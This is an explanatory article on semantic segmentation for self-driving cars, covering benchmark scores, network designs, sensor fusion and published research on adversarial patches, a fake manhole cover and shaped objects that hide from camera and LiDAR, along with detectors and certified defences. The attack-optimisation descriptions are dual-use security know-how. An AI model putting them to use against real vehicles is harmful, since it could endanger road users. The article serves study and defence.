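TP is the number of pixels the network correctly assigned to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigned and FN the number it missed. Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels. The network labels 80 pixels as pedestrian, and 60 of them are correct. It has wrongly assigned 20 pixels and missed 40, so the IoU is 60 / (60 + 20 + 40) = 0.5.

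The mean intersection over union (mIoU) averages this score over all classes. If all 19 classes score 80% and one falls to zero, the mIoU only drops to 75.8%, so a network that no longer recognised any riders would still have a respectable score. One entry in the official Cityscapes results table has an mIoU of 57.4% but an IoU of just 8.3% for traffic lights. FCN-8s, one of the first networks on the benchmark, scores 60.1% for traffic lights. Matching that would have raised the other entry's mIoU by only 2.7 percentage points.

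The score for a single class can also be misleading, because large objects contribute more pixels. If a nearby pedestrian covers 40,000 pixels and a distant one covers 400, a network that labels the first perfectly and misses the second still has an IoU of 40,000 / 40,400, or 99%.

Cityscapes therefore has a second score, which gives small objects more weight. In this example, the weighted score would be 50%. FCN-8s scores 77.1% for people on the ordinary measure and 55.9% on the weighted one.

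### From an image to a label for each pixel

FCN-8s comes from *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Shelhamer, Long and Darrell, 2016), which converted networks that classify whole images into networks that label pixels. A simple way to label pixels is to cut out a window around each position and classify it separately, but neighbouring windows overlap, so the network repeats most of its computation. A fully convolutional network processes the whole image at once. In the paper, this took 22 milliseconds for a 10 × 10 grid of outputs, while classifying 100 separate windows at 1.2 milliseconds each would have taken 120 milliseconds.

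The first part of a segmentation network is the encoder. Its early layers respond to edges and colours in a small area, and later layers combine these into larger shapes such as wheels or windows. The encoder also gradually shrinks the image. If it reduces the width and height of a 2,048 × 1,024-pixel Cityscapes image by a factor of 32, the result is a grid of 64 × 32 cells, each containing many numbers that describe the surrounding area.

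These cells contain good information about what is in the image but poor information about exactly where it is. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a pedestrian 0.5 m wide at 50 m is only 20 pixels wide, narrower than one cell. Cordts and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy by reducing the correct labels to a coarser grid. At a factor of 32, even these labels scored only 75.4%, and 53.7% on the measure that gives small objects more weight.

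The second part, the decoder, restores the resolution by enlarging the coarse grid and combining it with finer detail from earlier layers, through what Shelhamer and colleagues call skip connections. In the first Cityscapes results, the version without these connections scored 61.3%, while FCN-8s, which uses them to draw on two earlier layers, scored 65.3%.

Finally, the network computes a score z for each class at each pixel and converts the scores into probabilities:

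p(class) = e^z(class) / sum of e^z over all classes

If a pixel scores 2.0 for road, 1.5 for pavement and −1.0 for car, and there are no other classes, the probabilities are 60%, 37% and 3%, so the pixel is labelled road. The label map doesn't show that pavement was a close second, so a planner that receives only the map can't take that uncertainty into account.

### Why a pixel's surroundings matter

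A small grey area could belong to a road, a pavement or a wall. People decide by looking at the rest of the scene, and a network needs to do the same. *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a fully convolutional network that labels a boat as a car because of the boat's shape. The network could have avoided the error by using the surrounding river as context.

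In theory, the later layers of a deep network draw on the entire image, but in practice they rely on a much smaller area. The team's network, PSPNet, therefore averages the encoder's output at four scales, over the whole image and over grids of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 regions, then attaches these averages to the local information at every position. On ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, this raised the mIoU from 37.2% to 41.7%. The average over the whole image alone accounted for 2.8 points of the gain.

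Attackers can also exploit context, because a printed patch can change the labels of pixels it doesn't cover. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) found that these errors stay near the patch in convolutional networks but spread farther in transformers.

A transformer gathers context more directly. It divides the image into patches and calculates how relevant each patch is to every other. This can connect a kerb on the left with one on the right in a single step, but it takes a lot of computation. A Cityscapes image contains 8,192 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, or about 67 million pairs. Halving the patches' width and height would multiply the number of pairs by 16. Practical designs therefore avoid comparing all pairs at full resolution.

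### Accuracy and speed

The best network in the original Cityscapes paper scored 67.1%. The table compares FCN-8s with two later entries in the official results as of November 2024. PIDNet-S is a fast convolutional network, and GEELY-ATC-SEG is an anonymous entry without a published description.

| Class | FCN-8s | PIDNet-S | GEELY-ATC-SEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 97.4% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Car | 92.6% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
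| Person | 77.1% | 85.4% | 90.3% |
| Rider | 51.4% | 70.3% | 80.4% |
| Traffic sign | 65.0% | 76.4% | 84.9% |
| Pole | 47.4% | 65.5% | 76.3% |
| Truck | 35.3% | 68.1% | 86.9% |
| All 19 classes | 65.3% | 78.6% | 86.7% |

Most of the progress came from thin objects and less common vehicles, since roads and cars were already easy in 2016.

Transformers have no clear lead on this benchmark. On the validation images, *FoR-Net* (2026) lists convolutional networks at 77 to 81%, including PSPNet at 78.4%. *A3-FPN* (2026) reports 80.8% and 81.1% for two transformers, SegFormer and Mask2Former, but about two points of each score came from an added module. Training on other images first seems to matter more. InternImage, which has a convolutional encoder, reached 86.1% on the test set after first training on 427 million images. VLTSeg, which starts from a vision-language model, reached 86.4%.

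Developers can also leave such an encoder unchanged and train only a decoder for it. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an encoder with 7 billion parameters that matched the best result on ADE20K this way. A car needs a much smaller encoder. *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation with Optimized RetinaNet Architectures for Embedded Automotive Systems* (2026) compares encoders on the kind of small computer that fits in a vehicle. The standard encoder scored 76.8% and processed 9.4 images per second, while a lighter one with 6.8 million parameters scored 74.1% and processed 28.9. At 60 km/h, the car travels 1.8 m between results with the standard encoder and 0.6 m with the lighter one. The shorter distance is probably worth the loss of 2.7 points.

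Desktop speeds are a poor guide to this choice. CABiNet, another network in the official table, processes 76 images per second on a desktop graphics card but only 8 on the same type of small computer. Ultralytics, which develops the YOLO networks, reports its own figure of up to 83.6% on the validation images for its latest models, but the most accurate of these may not be the fastest.

### From labels to a path

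A planner rarely needs all 19 classes. Mistaking a wall beside the road for a building makes little difference, but confusing road with pavement could send the car towards people. The mIoU counts both errors in the same way. Cityscapes also publishes a score for broad categories, in which FCN-8s rises to 85.7%, but road and pavement belong to the same category, so this score does not count the more dangerous error.

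Networks built for driving therefore often predict the drivable area directly. *Single-Eye View* (2026) does this in the same network as object detection, so the two tasks share most of the computation. *AurigaNet* (2026) adds lane markings and reports an IoU of 85.2% for the drivable area and 60.8% for lanes. The lanes may still be useful to a planner despite the lower score. If the network draws a 4-pixel-wide marking one pixel too far to the side, 3 pixels overlap out of 5, so the IoU is only 0.6.

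The planner works in metres, so the software has to transfer the labels from the image to a view from above. On a flat road, a pixel v rows below the horizon shows a point at a distance of:

D = f × h / v

Here f is the focal length in pixels and h is the height of the camera. With f = 2,000 and h = 1.5 m, a kerb 20 m away appears 150 rows below the horizon, and one 60 m away appears 50 rows below it. An error of one row changes the estimated distance to the nearer kerb by 13 cm and to the farther one by more than a metre.

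The formula also fails for anything that rises above the road. A point 1 m above the road on the back of a car 20 m away appears 50 rows below the horizon, so the software would place it 60 m away. Systems avoid this error by measuring distance with LiDAR or by using a network trained to produce the view from above directly.

An occupancy grid divides this view into small squares and stores the probability that each one contains something solid. A 3D version uses small cubes, which lets the car distinguish a bridge overhead from a barrier. The software updates the odds with every new image:

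new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p)

If a grid square starts with a 50% probability of containing an obstacle and three images in a row each indicate one with a probability of 70%, the square's probability rises to about 93%. A repeated error, such as a shadow mistaken for an obstacle in each image, raises it just as much. Voting over several frames has the same weakness.

The grid is most useful for objects that have no class, such as a mattress on the motorway. The network must assign one of its known classes to every pixel, so it may label the mattress as a wall. The car will still avoid it as long as the label isn't road. A flat object is more dangerous because the network may label it as part of the road surface. Cityscapes barely tests this, since pixels that the annotators marked as unclear don't count towards the score.

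Segmentation can also help train a network that does not output a segmentation in the car. PSPNet has a second classifier partway through the network that helps the earlier layers learn and is removed after training. End-to-end driving systems can use segmentation labels in a similar way, to teach the network where the road is without having it give the planner a finished map.

Waymo trained its STELLAR detector to predict occupied space, lanes and road edges as well as bounding boxes. Carmakers publish too little for outsiders to tell which of these predictions their planners use and which only help train the model.

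### Labels for LiDAR points

LiDAR points already have a position in metres, so their labels need no conversion from the image. The best-known collection is SemanticKITTI, published in 2019, which assigns a class to every point in a set of recordings from the area around Karlsruhe. It distinguishes moving cars from parked ones. Its standard single-sweep test also covers 19 classes, but sky isn't one of them because it returns no echo.

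Some networks sort the points into voxels, as many object detectors do. Others unroll the sweep into an image with one row per beam and one column per direction, where each pixel stores a distance instead of a colour. An ordinary image network can then label this image. Waymo's 64-beam roof LiDAR would produce an image of about 64 × 2,650 pixels, with far less vertical detail than a camera image.

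A car can combine the two sensors by projecting each LiDAR point into the camera image and copying the label of the pixel where it lands. This gives exact positions for classes that the camera recognises better than the LiDAR does. Errors occur mainly at the edges of objects, because the sensors sit in different places and the LiDAR may measure part of a wall that a pedestrian hides from the camera. The software then labels these wall points as a person, which puts a false pedestrian metres behind the real one.

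### Night, fog and unfamiliar places

Light affects segmentation even in good weather. When Cordts and colleagues tested a fully convolutional network on images from different times of year, it scored 3.8 points higher on those from the end of the year than on the whole test set. They suspect the softer light of cloudy autumn days caused the difference. In a second test, the network scored 4.5 points higher on images from cold days, which were mostly cloudy.

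A network can perform well in a city it wasn't trained on. One trained only on Cityscapes correctly labelled an average of 72.6% of the pixels in each class on images from Cambridge. The best earlier result on those images was 62.9%, from a network made for that dataset.

Larger differences between training and test scenes lower scores much more. *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) trained a network on labelled scenes from a computer game and adapted it to the real streets of Cityscapes. The network scored 54.4%, while networks with the same type of encoder score 77% or more when trained on labelled Cityscapes images.

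The effect of fog, rain, snow and darkness is harder to judge from the available scores. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) tested networks on ACDC, a collection of street images in these conditions, and reported scores between 36.6% and 44.6%. But the networks had learned only seven Cityscapes classes and had to label 19, so the conditions explain only part of the low scores. Even for road, the networks reached an IoU of only 74 to 86%, compared with 97.4% for FCN-8s on Cityscapes.

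Houben and colleagues write that a different camera or a rare event, such as a carnival procession, can also reduce accuracy. One remedy they describe is a second network that estimates whether each pixel belongs to any class the first network was trained to recognise. In 2021 they found only a few such methods for segmentation. A planner could treat the unfamiliar areas as obstacles, but the car would then also brake for harmless ones, such as a strangely coloured patch of new asphalt.

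## Printed patches against semantic segmentation

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues used a faint digital change, spread over the whole image, to make a segmentation network stop labelling pedestrians while it labelled most of the remaining scene as before. An attacker would need access to the car's camera data to use this method. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) points out that anyone with that access has more effective ways to cause harm.

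A printed patch needs no such access, because an attacker can put it on a billboard. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, tested such patches on Cityscapes images, in a driving simulator and beside a real road. The follow-up study by Rossolini and colleagues added attacks with two patches, attacks that try to make the model predict a chosen class, and a method for detecting attacks.

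### Training one pattern on many views

The attacks are white-box. A program starts with a random pattern, pastes it into street images and adjusts its colours to increase the network's errors. It varies the patch's size and position, so the pattern has to work from many views, like an RP2 sticker. The aim is to find the pattern δ that maximises:

average over images x and views t of L(f(x with t(δ) pasted in), y)

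Here f is the network, y the correct labels and L the loss over all pixels outside the patch. L excludes the patch because mislabelling a billboard does little harm.

The usual loss for a pixel is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A pixel's influence on the search for a patch is then proportional to 1 − p. A correctly labelled pixel with p = 0.9 has an influence of 0.1, while a mislabelled pixel with p = 0.01 has an influence of 0.99. The search therefore adjusts the patch mostly for pixels that the network already mislabels.

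Nesti and colleagues fixed this by treating the two groups separately:

direction of change = γ × g₁ / ‖g₁‖ + (1 − γ) × g₂ / ‖g₂‖

The direction g₁ increases the loss on pixels that the network still classifies correctly, and g₂ increases it on pixels that are already misclassified. Dividing each direction by its length removes the advantage of the misclassified pixels. The weight γ is the share of pixels that are still correct, so it starts high and falls as the attack succeeds. In a test on the network ICNet, this method had almost finished after 25 passes through the training images, while an attack using the usual loss was still improving slowly after 200.

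### Results on Cityscapes images

Rossolini and colleagues trained each pattern on 250 images and tested it on the 500 validation images. They attacked ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, three convolutional networks fast enough for use in a car. The table shows the mIoU outside the patch, first with a random pattern and then with the optimised one. The random pattern shows how much accuracy the network loses just because something covers part of the scene.

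| Network | Patch covers 2% of image | 4% | 9% | Two patches, 9% in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 76% → 62% | 75% → 55% | 75% → 43% | 68% → 21% |
| BiSeNet | 67% → 48% | 67% → 32% | 65% → 22% | 60% → 20% |
| DDRNet | 77% → 70% | 77% → 63% | 76% → 53% | 72% → 35% |

Two patches usually did more damage than a single patch of the same total area, except against BiSeNet at the smaller sizes. The slower PSPNet was far more vulnerable than any of these three. In the tests by Nesti and colleagues, the largest patch reduced its mIoU from 67% to 1%.

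Patterns trained for one fixed position reduced accuracy on the Cityscapes images even more. The largest one cut DDRNet's mIoU to 9%, compared with 45% for a pattern trained on many views. (Nesti and colleagues' scores are lower than those in the table, probably because they include the area under the patch.) But the fixed-position patterns were hardly better than random ones in the simulator, so a high success rate on edited images can be a poor guide to the threat on a road.

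### A billboard in a simulator

For the second test, the team put billboards at three places in a virtual town in the CARLA simulator and retrained the networks on CARLA images. Each patch was 7.5 m wide and 3.75 m high. The simulator drew the billboard as part of the scene, with its own lighting and perspective, instead of pasting the pattern into a finished image.

The strongest version of the attack used the exact positions of the camera and billboard during training, but it lowered the mIoU by only 2 to 13 percentage points compared with a random pattern, with a median of 4. When Rossolini and colleagues used two billboards of the same size, the median drop rose to 8 points. A single patch on Cityscapes had lowered the same networks' mIoU by 7 to 43 points. The two sets of scores aren't fully comparable, because the networks were already less accurate in the simulator and the simulator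 scores include the billboard itself.

### A poster beside a real road

The outdoor test targeted only ICNet. The team drove through its own city with a dashboard camera, trained a pattern on 1,000 of the images and printed it as a poster 2 m wide and 1 m high. ICNet mislabelled a significant area around the poster but not the parts of the image far from it. A poster with a random pattern had no such effect.

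Nobody had labelled these images by hand, so Rossolini and colleagues couldn't calculate an mIoU or say exactly how much the attack weakened outdoors. Instead, they painted over the poster in white and counted how many labels elsewhere in the image changed. Fewer than 15% changed in the earlier frames, when the car was still some way off, but the effect grew as the car approached.

The size of the poster explains part of this. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the poster covers 400 × 200 pixels at 10 m, as much as the middle-sized patch in the table. At 20 m it covers only 1% of the image, less than half the area of the smallest patch. A car at 60 km/h needs 20 m for a hard stop, so a poster that hides a pedestrian only at shorter distances would work too late to prevent the car from stopping in time. A false obstacle at those distances could still make the car brake unnecessarily.

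In *Supplementary material for the paper “Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation”* (2022), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues note that they chose a small poster to save money and that legal billboards are larger. A billboard 7.5 m wide would reach 400 pixels at 37.5 m. The simulated billboards were that wide but had little effect in most scenes, so a bigger poster might not be enough.

The main paper concludes that the results cast doubt on the practical relevance of these attacks, while the supplement calls them a possible "actual threat". The average scores support the first view, but an average can hide an error in a dangerous place. In the simulator, when the billboard was close, ICNet mislabelled parts of the pavement, where pedestrians are likely to be.

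### Why the errors spread

PSPNet is especially exposed because it uses an average over the whole image as context. Suppose that a patch covers 9% of the image and raises one feature there to 20 times its normal value. The average then becomes:

0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 20 ≈ 2.7 times normal

Every position, even on the far side of the street, receives this distorted average, which probably contributes to PSPNet's collapse. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Kontár and Horváth, 2022) cites earlier work that also found networks with a larger field of view more sensitive to local attacks.

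Kontár and Horváth show that an attacker may need to change very little in a digital image. When they replaced a 2 × 2 pixel square on a parked car's lamp, the network DeepLabV3 changed its labels for 7,461 pixels. In another image, a patch removed a pedestrian from the labels. They trained each of these patches for the one image in which they tested it, so the results don't show whether a patch would work when a car's camera views it from changing distances.

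### Why a chosen error is harder

Causing a particular error is harder than causing any error. To erase pedestrians, a patch has to change their labels without changing those of the road, cars and buildings. Rossolini and colleagues tried this with two patches. They replaced each pedestrian in the target labels with the nearest other class, and in a separate attack they tried to turn the road into pavement. The table shows the IoU of the attacked class before and after optimisation. A low value after optimisation means the attack succeeded.

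| Attack | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to pavement, patches made for one image | 96% → 81% | 96% → 7% | 97% → 0% |
| Road to pavement, same patches for all images | 98% → 94% | 98% → 37% | 98% → 12% |
| Pedestrians erased, patches made for one image | 48% → 19% | 56% → 30% | 65% → 26% |
| Pedestrians erased, same patches for all images | 76% → 73% | 85% → 70% | 89% → 88% |

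An attacker with a printed poster needs the second kind of patch, because the scene changes with every frame. This kind barely worked against pedestrians on two of the three networks. The road was an easier target, perhaps because it is nearly always at the bottom of the image, whereas pedestrians appear in different places and poses. The attack on the road could be serious for a car that uses DDRNet, since the planner might find no road to drive on.

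Kontár and Horváth argue that no patch of limited size can produce every possible set of labels. They base this on an estimate of how many different outputs a network can produce when only the patch changes. For very small patches, counting the possible patterns is enough. A patch of 2 × 2 pixels has 12 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10²⁹ patterns. With 19 classes, the 7,461 affected pixels could be labelled in 19^7,461 ways, a number with more than 9,500 digits, so the patch can produce only a tiny fraction of them.

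This limit should give drivers little reassurance, because an attacker needs only one harmful set of labels. Kontár and Horváth acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out practical attacks. In a small physical test with toy-like shapes, they stuck a printed patch on a cylinder, and the network labelled the cylinder a cube.

### A manhole cover that looks like an obstacle

A patch on the road surface lies in the car's path, where even a local error could affect the planner. In *Adversarial Manhole*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) designed a patch that resembles a manhole cover. It simultaneously attacks a segmentation network and a depth network, which estimates distances from a single camera image. The aim is to make the car stop or swerve for an obstacle that doesn't exist.

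The program minimises a weighted sum of losses. One is small when the depth network estimates that the cover is very close to the camera, and two others are small when the segmentation network labels it as something other than road, preferably a wall, person or vehicle. The rest keep the pattern smooth enough to print and similar to pictures of real manhole covers. During training, the program uses the known depth of the simulated scene to lay the pattern flat on the road.

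On test images from CARLA, the cover changed the estimated distances in its area by 43% on average. DDRNet mislabelled 96% of the cover's pixels that it had previously labelled as road. An ordinary manhole cover caused a depth error of 3% and no wrong labels. The depth errors spread over more than twice the cover's area. The wrong labels spread over an area about equal to the cover's with DDRNet as the target, and roughly three times the cover's with ICNet.

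The team then placed the cover in the simulated town and filmed it from an approaching car. The attack was weaker there, changing at most 75% of the labels. It affected the depth network only within 2.4 m and the segmentation network only within 2.2 m. At 60 km/h, a car covers 2.4 m in 0.14 seconds, or fewer than three frames at 20 frames per second, so software that waits for several consistent frames might never react. At 5 km/h the car would take 1.7 seconds, so the attack is more plausible against a car that is parking or moving slowly in traffic.

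The range is short partly because Suryanto and colleagues trained the pattern for distances of about 1.8 to 2.6 m. A pattern trained for longer distances might work from farther away, but the cover would look much smaller and flatter in the image. The researchers call their simulator test a physical simulation, but they did not print a cover or test a real car. A LiDAR would measure a flat cover at its true distance, so a car with one could notice the conflict with the camera segmentation.

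### Patches that fail on other networks

Shekhar and colleagues tested how well patches transfer by training one for each of seven networks and trying it on the other six. Each patch covered about 2% of a Cityscapes image. The last column shows the largest drop, in percentage points, caused by a patch trained for a different network.

| Network | mIoU with random patch | With its own patch | Largest drop from another network's patch |
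|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 90.0% | 79.1% | 0.1 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2% | 73.2% | 0.1 |
| PIDNet-S | 86.5% | 77.9% | 0.2 |
| ICNet | 65.6% | 62.0% | 0.2 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.1% | 65.1% | None |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.4% | 29.9% | None |
| SegFormer | 81.2% | 44.9% | 0.2 |

Patches made for one network had almost no effect on others, even among the three sizes of PIDNet, which share a design. The advertisements that Fernandez and colleagues tested on vision-language driving models transferred far better. The PIDNet scores look too high, since PIDNet-S reaches only 78.6% in the official Cityscapes results. The downloaded networks may also have been trained on the validation images, but this is unlikely to explain why the patches didn't transfer.

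Nesti and colleagues had found a little more transfer with larger patches. A patch made for ICNet reduced DDRNet's mIoU to 62%, compared with 71% for a random patch and 59% for a patch made for DDRNet itself. However, the share of pixels labelled correctly, averaged across classes, fell only from 80% to 79%, so the drop in mIoU probably overstates the effect.

SegFormer is the only transformer in the table. In one example from Shekhar and colleagues, its patch caused it to label sky and trees as "building" far to the left of the patch and above it. The convolutional networks' errors stayed closer to the patch. For example, PIDNet-L labeled an area in the middle of the road as pavement.

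The type of network doesn't by itself determine how far a patch's effect spreads, though. PSPNet is convolutional, and patches ruined its labels across the whole image. BiSeNetV2, also convolutional, lost 38 points of accuracy, slightly more than SegFormer. Errors next to a small patch are unlikely to explain a loss that large, but the published examples don't include BiSeNetV2, so they don't show where its errors fell. How widely a network gathers context, and how it uses that context, may matter more than whether it is a transformer.

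Shekhar and colleagues describe their attack as more realistic than earlier ones because they varied the street images during training. But they always pasted the patch into the centre of the image at the same size and brightness, while a real poster grows and moves in the image as the car approaches. So although their results are strong evidence about how well the attack transfers between networks, they are weak evidence about how well it would work on a road.

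### LiDAR labels, lane markings and production cars

Printed patterns don't show up in a LiDAR point cloud, so in 2021 Zhu and colleagues attacked the semantic segmentation of LiDAR points by placing simple objects, such as pieces of cardboard, in the scene.

Attacks on lane finding alter the road surface instead. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab put small stickers on the road that led a Tesla on Autopilot into the oncoming lane. Software can find lanes without labelling every pixel, so this test is not evidence that printed patches against segmentation work on production cars. None of the patch studies described above used a production car.

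### Detecting unusual activity

Rossolini and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison of defences. It can make a patch less effective, but it doesn't tell the car that an image is under attack. They built a detector instead, based on the observation that effective patches produce unusually high values inside the network. The detector works in four steps:

1. At each position in one layer of the network, it takes the largest value c.
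2. It subtracts the average for normal images and divides by the standard deviation.
3. It adds up all the results above a threshold that only 0.1% of values in normal images exceed.
4. It raises an alarm if the sum is too high.

On Cityscapes, this method separated patched images from normal ones perfectly for BiSeNet. It added little computing time, whereas an older method of the same kind slowed the networks by 20 to 50%.

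A defence also has to withstand attackers who know about it. The team therefore trained new patches to cause errors while keeping the network's internal values low. Patches that avoided detection did little more damage than random ones, and the detector caught the most harmful patches without any false alarms. Patches between these extremes could escape detection while still causing some errors.

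The detector was less reliable outdoors, where the printed poster raised the internal values less. The researchers lowered the alarm threshold until 1% of normal calibration images triggered it. At 20 frames per second, that rate would mean a false alarm every five seconds on average. Even then, the detector missed one frame in which the poster had changed the labels in several areas, though it caught two later frames. The detector also doesn't correct the labels when it raises an alarm.

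### What a certificate can guarantee

A certified defence has a mathematical proof that no patch up to a certain size can defeat it, whatever the patch's pattern. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) presents Demasked Smoothing, which its developers believe to be the first such defence for segmentation. It masks parts of the image and works with any segmentation network without retraining.

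Software can use masks to prove that a patch didn't cause a label. In a simplified example, it makes ten copies of an image and covers a different area in each, so that any patch up to the size limit is completely hidden in at least one copy. It then labels every copy. If a pixel is labeled as road in all ten, that includes a copy where the patch is hidden, so the patch can't have caused the label. If the labels differ, the software treats the pixel's label as uncertain.

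The guarantee covers only the influence of the patch. If the network would mistake a flat obstacle for road even without a patch, it may give all ten copies the same wrong label. The masks also hide real objects, especially small ones such as a distant pedestrian, so the labels may differ between copies even when there is no attack. The car must then use either an uncertified label or no label.

Labelling ten copies also takes ten times as long. A network that processes 28.9 images per second would slow to 2.9, and a car at 60 km/h would travel almost 6 m between results.

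The size limit is a particular problem for roadside posters because it is a share of the image, and a poster fills more of the image as the car approaches. A proof for patches of up to 1% of the image would cover the team's 2 m poster only while the car is at least about 20 m away. At closer range, where the attack was strongest in the outdoor test, the poster exceeds the limit.

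## One object that deceives camera and LiDAR together

A poster can mislead a camera without changing the distances a LiDAR measures, and false LiDAR points do not appear in the camera image. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested the assumption that a car with both sensors is well protected because an attacker would have to fool both at once. They designed objects, including a traffic cone, whose shape makes the camera and LiDAR software miss them simultaneously.

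How much a second sensor helps depends on where the car's software combines the two and what it does when they disagree.

### Early, middle and late fusion

Early fusion joins the sensor data before detection, and late fusion joins finished detections. Most recent research detectors merge the data between these two stages. One part of the network computes features from the image, another computes them from the point cloud, and a third merges the two sets and outputs a single list of boxes. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of merging. Some networks line up the features by position, for example in a shared view from above. Others use a transformer to learn which image features belong with which part of the point cloud.

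Some systems use the sensors in sequence. A camera detector draws a box in the image, and a LiDAR network then searches only the points inside that box. If the camera detector misses an object, the LiDAR network cannot find it either.

Apollo and Autoware, the two open-source driving systems that Cao and colleagues attacked, use late fusion with handwritten rules. With this design, engineers can replace one detector without retraining the other and trace an error to its source.

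### When the sensors disagree

A late-fusion system can always trust the same sensor, accept an object if either sensor reports it, or accept it only if both do. In a hypothetical example, the camera software misses 5% of pedestrians and reports a phantom in 1% of empty places, while the LiDAR software misses 4% and reports phantoms in 2%. The last two columns show the effect of an attack that makes the LiDAR software miss every pedestrian or report a phantom every time.

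| Rule | Pedestrians missed | Phantoms accepted | Missed under LiDAR removal attack | Accepted under LiDAR injection attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the camera | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Trust the LiDAR | 4% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Either | 0.2% | 3% | 5% | 100% |
| Both | 8.8% | 0.02% | 100% | 1% |

The "either" rule almost eliminates missed pedestrians but accepts more phantoms than either sensor would alone. With the "both" rule, the car accepts almost no phantoms but misses more pedestrians. Only a car that ignores its LiDAR withstands both attacks, and that car has no protection if the attacker targets the camera instead. A manufacturer could combine the rules, for instance by having the car slow down when one sensor detects an object and brake hard only when both do.

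The calculation also assumes that the two sensors make mistakes independently, but fog can weaken both at once. Cao and colleagues set out to create an object that both detectors miss, which would raise the missed share to 100% in every row.

In early and middle fusion, the network learns from its training data how much weight to give each sensor, rather than following a rule that engineers wrote. Engineers therefore can't look up what it will do when the camera and LiDAR conflict.

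### A strange load on the roof

The first attacks with specially shaped objects targeted only LiDAR. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a 3D-printed object that Apollo's LiDAR software missed in all 36 frames of a test from a moving car. The software detected an ordinary box in 12 of 18 frames.

That object hid only itself. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) describes one that hides a car when placed on its roof. The team's program repeatedly changed the object's surface, calculated which points a LiDAR would measure on it, and kept changes that lowered the detector's confidence that a car was there. A single shape hid about 80% of the cars in the KITTI recordings when tested against PIXOR, a detector that works on a view from above. A random object had only a small effect.

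Tu and colleagues inserted the object's points into recorded data rather than building it. The attack transferred poorly between PIXOR and other types of detector, at rates of 8 to 20%. The study is still relevant to ordinary traffic, because people carry furniture and canoes on car roofs and detectors are rarely trained on such loads. Adding random rooftop shapes to the training data made the detector miss fewer cars.

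Results with such objects are hard to compare. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to differences in test set-ups and hardware. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues published a common test procedure and used it to transfer simulated attacks to a real LiDAR.

A camera would still record the car under the rooftop object, so these attacks left the question about fusion open.

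### One shape for two sensors

A change in an object's shape affects both sensors, unlike a sticker. A dent in a traffic cone moves some LiDAR points farther away and alters the cone's outline and shading in the camera image.

Cao and colleagues started from a digital model of an ordinary object, whose surface consists of many small flat faces, and let a program move the corners of these faces. The program looked for the shape S that minimises:

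average over positions t of [C(t(S)) + L(t(S))] + λ × R(S)

C and L are the camera and LiDAR networks' confidence values for the object at position t. R penalises surfaces that are too rough to print or that extend below the road, and λ sets its weight. In the main tests, no corner could move more than 2 cm in any of the three dimensions. The team left the colours unchanged so the object would not look suspicious.

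An attacker who minimises the sum of the two networks' confidence values does not need to know the fusion rule, because no rule can recover an object that neither network detects.

To improve the shape, the program has to calculate how each small movement of a corner would change C and L. It simulates a camera and a LiDAR at their positions on the car, so that the image and the point cloud show the same object. The LiDAR calculation is difficult because Apollo's network sorts the points into a grid and uses features such as the number of points in each cell. Moving a point by a millimetre usually changes no count, but when the point crosses a cell boundary, two counts jump. The program can't calculate from these counts which direction is better, so Cao and colleagues replaced the jump with a steep but smooth curve during the search.

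For the traffic cone, the method succeeded in all 100 test scenes, while a trial-and-error search succeeded in 9 and random dents of similar size in 8.

### From recorded scenes to a simulated crash

| Test | Sensors | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects inserted into recorded street scenes | Both | Always detected | Missed by both in 91 to 100% of scenes |
| 75 cm cube on a real road | LiDAR only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
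| Model road at a scale of 1:6.67 | Both | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed by both at 18 of 20 positions |
| Driving simulator | Both | No crashes in 100 runs | 100 crashes in 100 runs |

The recorded scenes came from KITTI, and the team chose only those in which the networks detected the ordinary object. It tested four combinations of two LiDAR networks and two camera networks. The networks missed the altered cone and an altered bench every time, and they missed a toy car in 91 to 97% of scenes. The cone's average success rate stayed above 95% at distances from 5 to 35 m. The average fell to 76% when the team limited each movement to half a centimetre.

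A toy car designed for one combination also fooled the other three in about 75% of cases on average. Two of those three always shared one network with the original combination, so this average is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears.

The physical evidence is more limited. The researchers lost access to their test vehicle before they could try the camera, so they built a model road out of printed paper. They placed a cone about 15 cm high on it and recorded it with a phone camera and a real LiDAR. At full scale, the cone would have been 3 to 3.5 m from the sensors. A car braking hard can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 25 km/h or less, so the test doesn't show whether a printed cone would stay undetected at the longer distances cars need to stop from higher speeds.

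In the simulator, Apollo drove at 30 km/h along a single lane. Both networks missed the altered cone in every frame, so the tracker never received a detection. Cao and colleagues counted any contact as a crash, although the damage would depend on the object's weight. They did not test a real self-driving car or a system with neural fusion, and they assumed that the attacker fully knows both networks.

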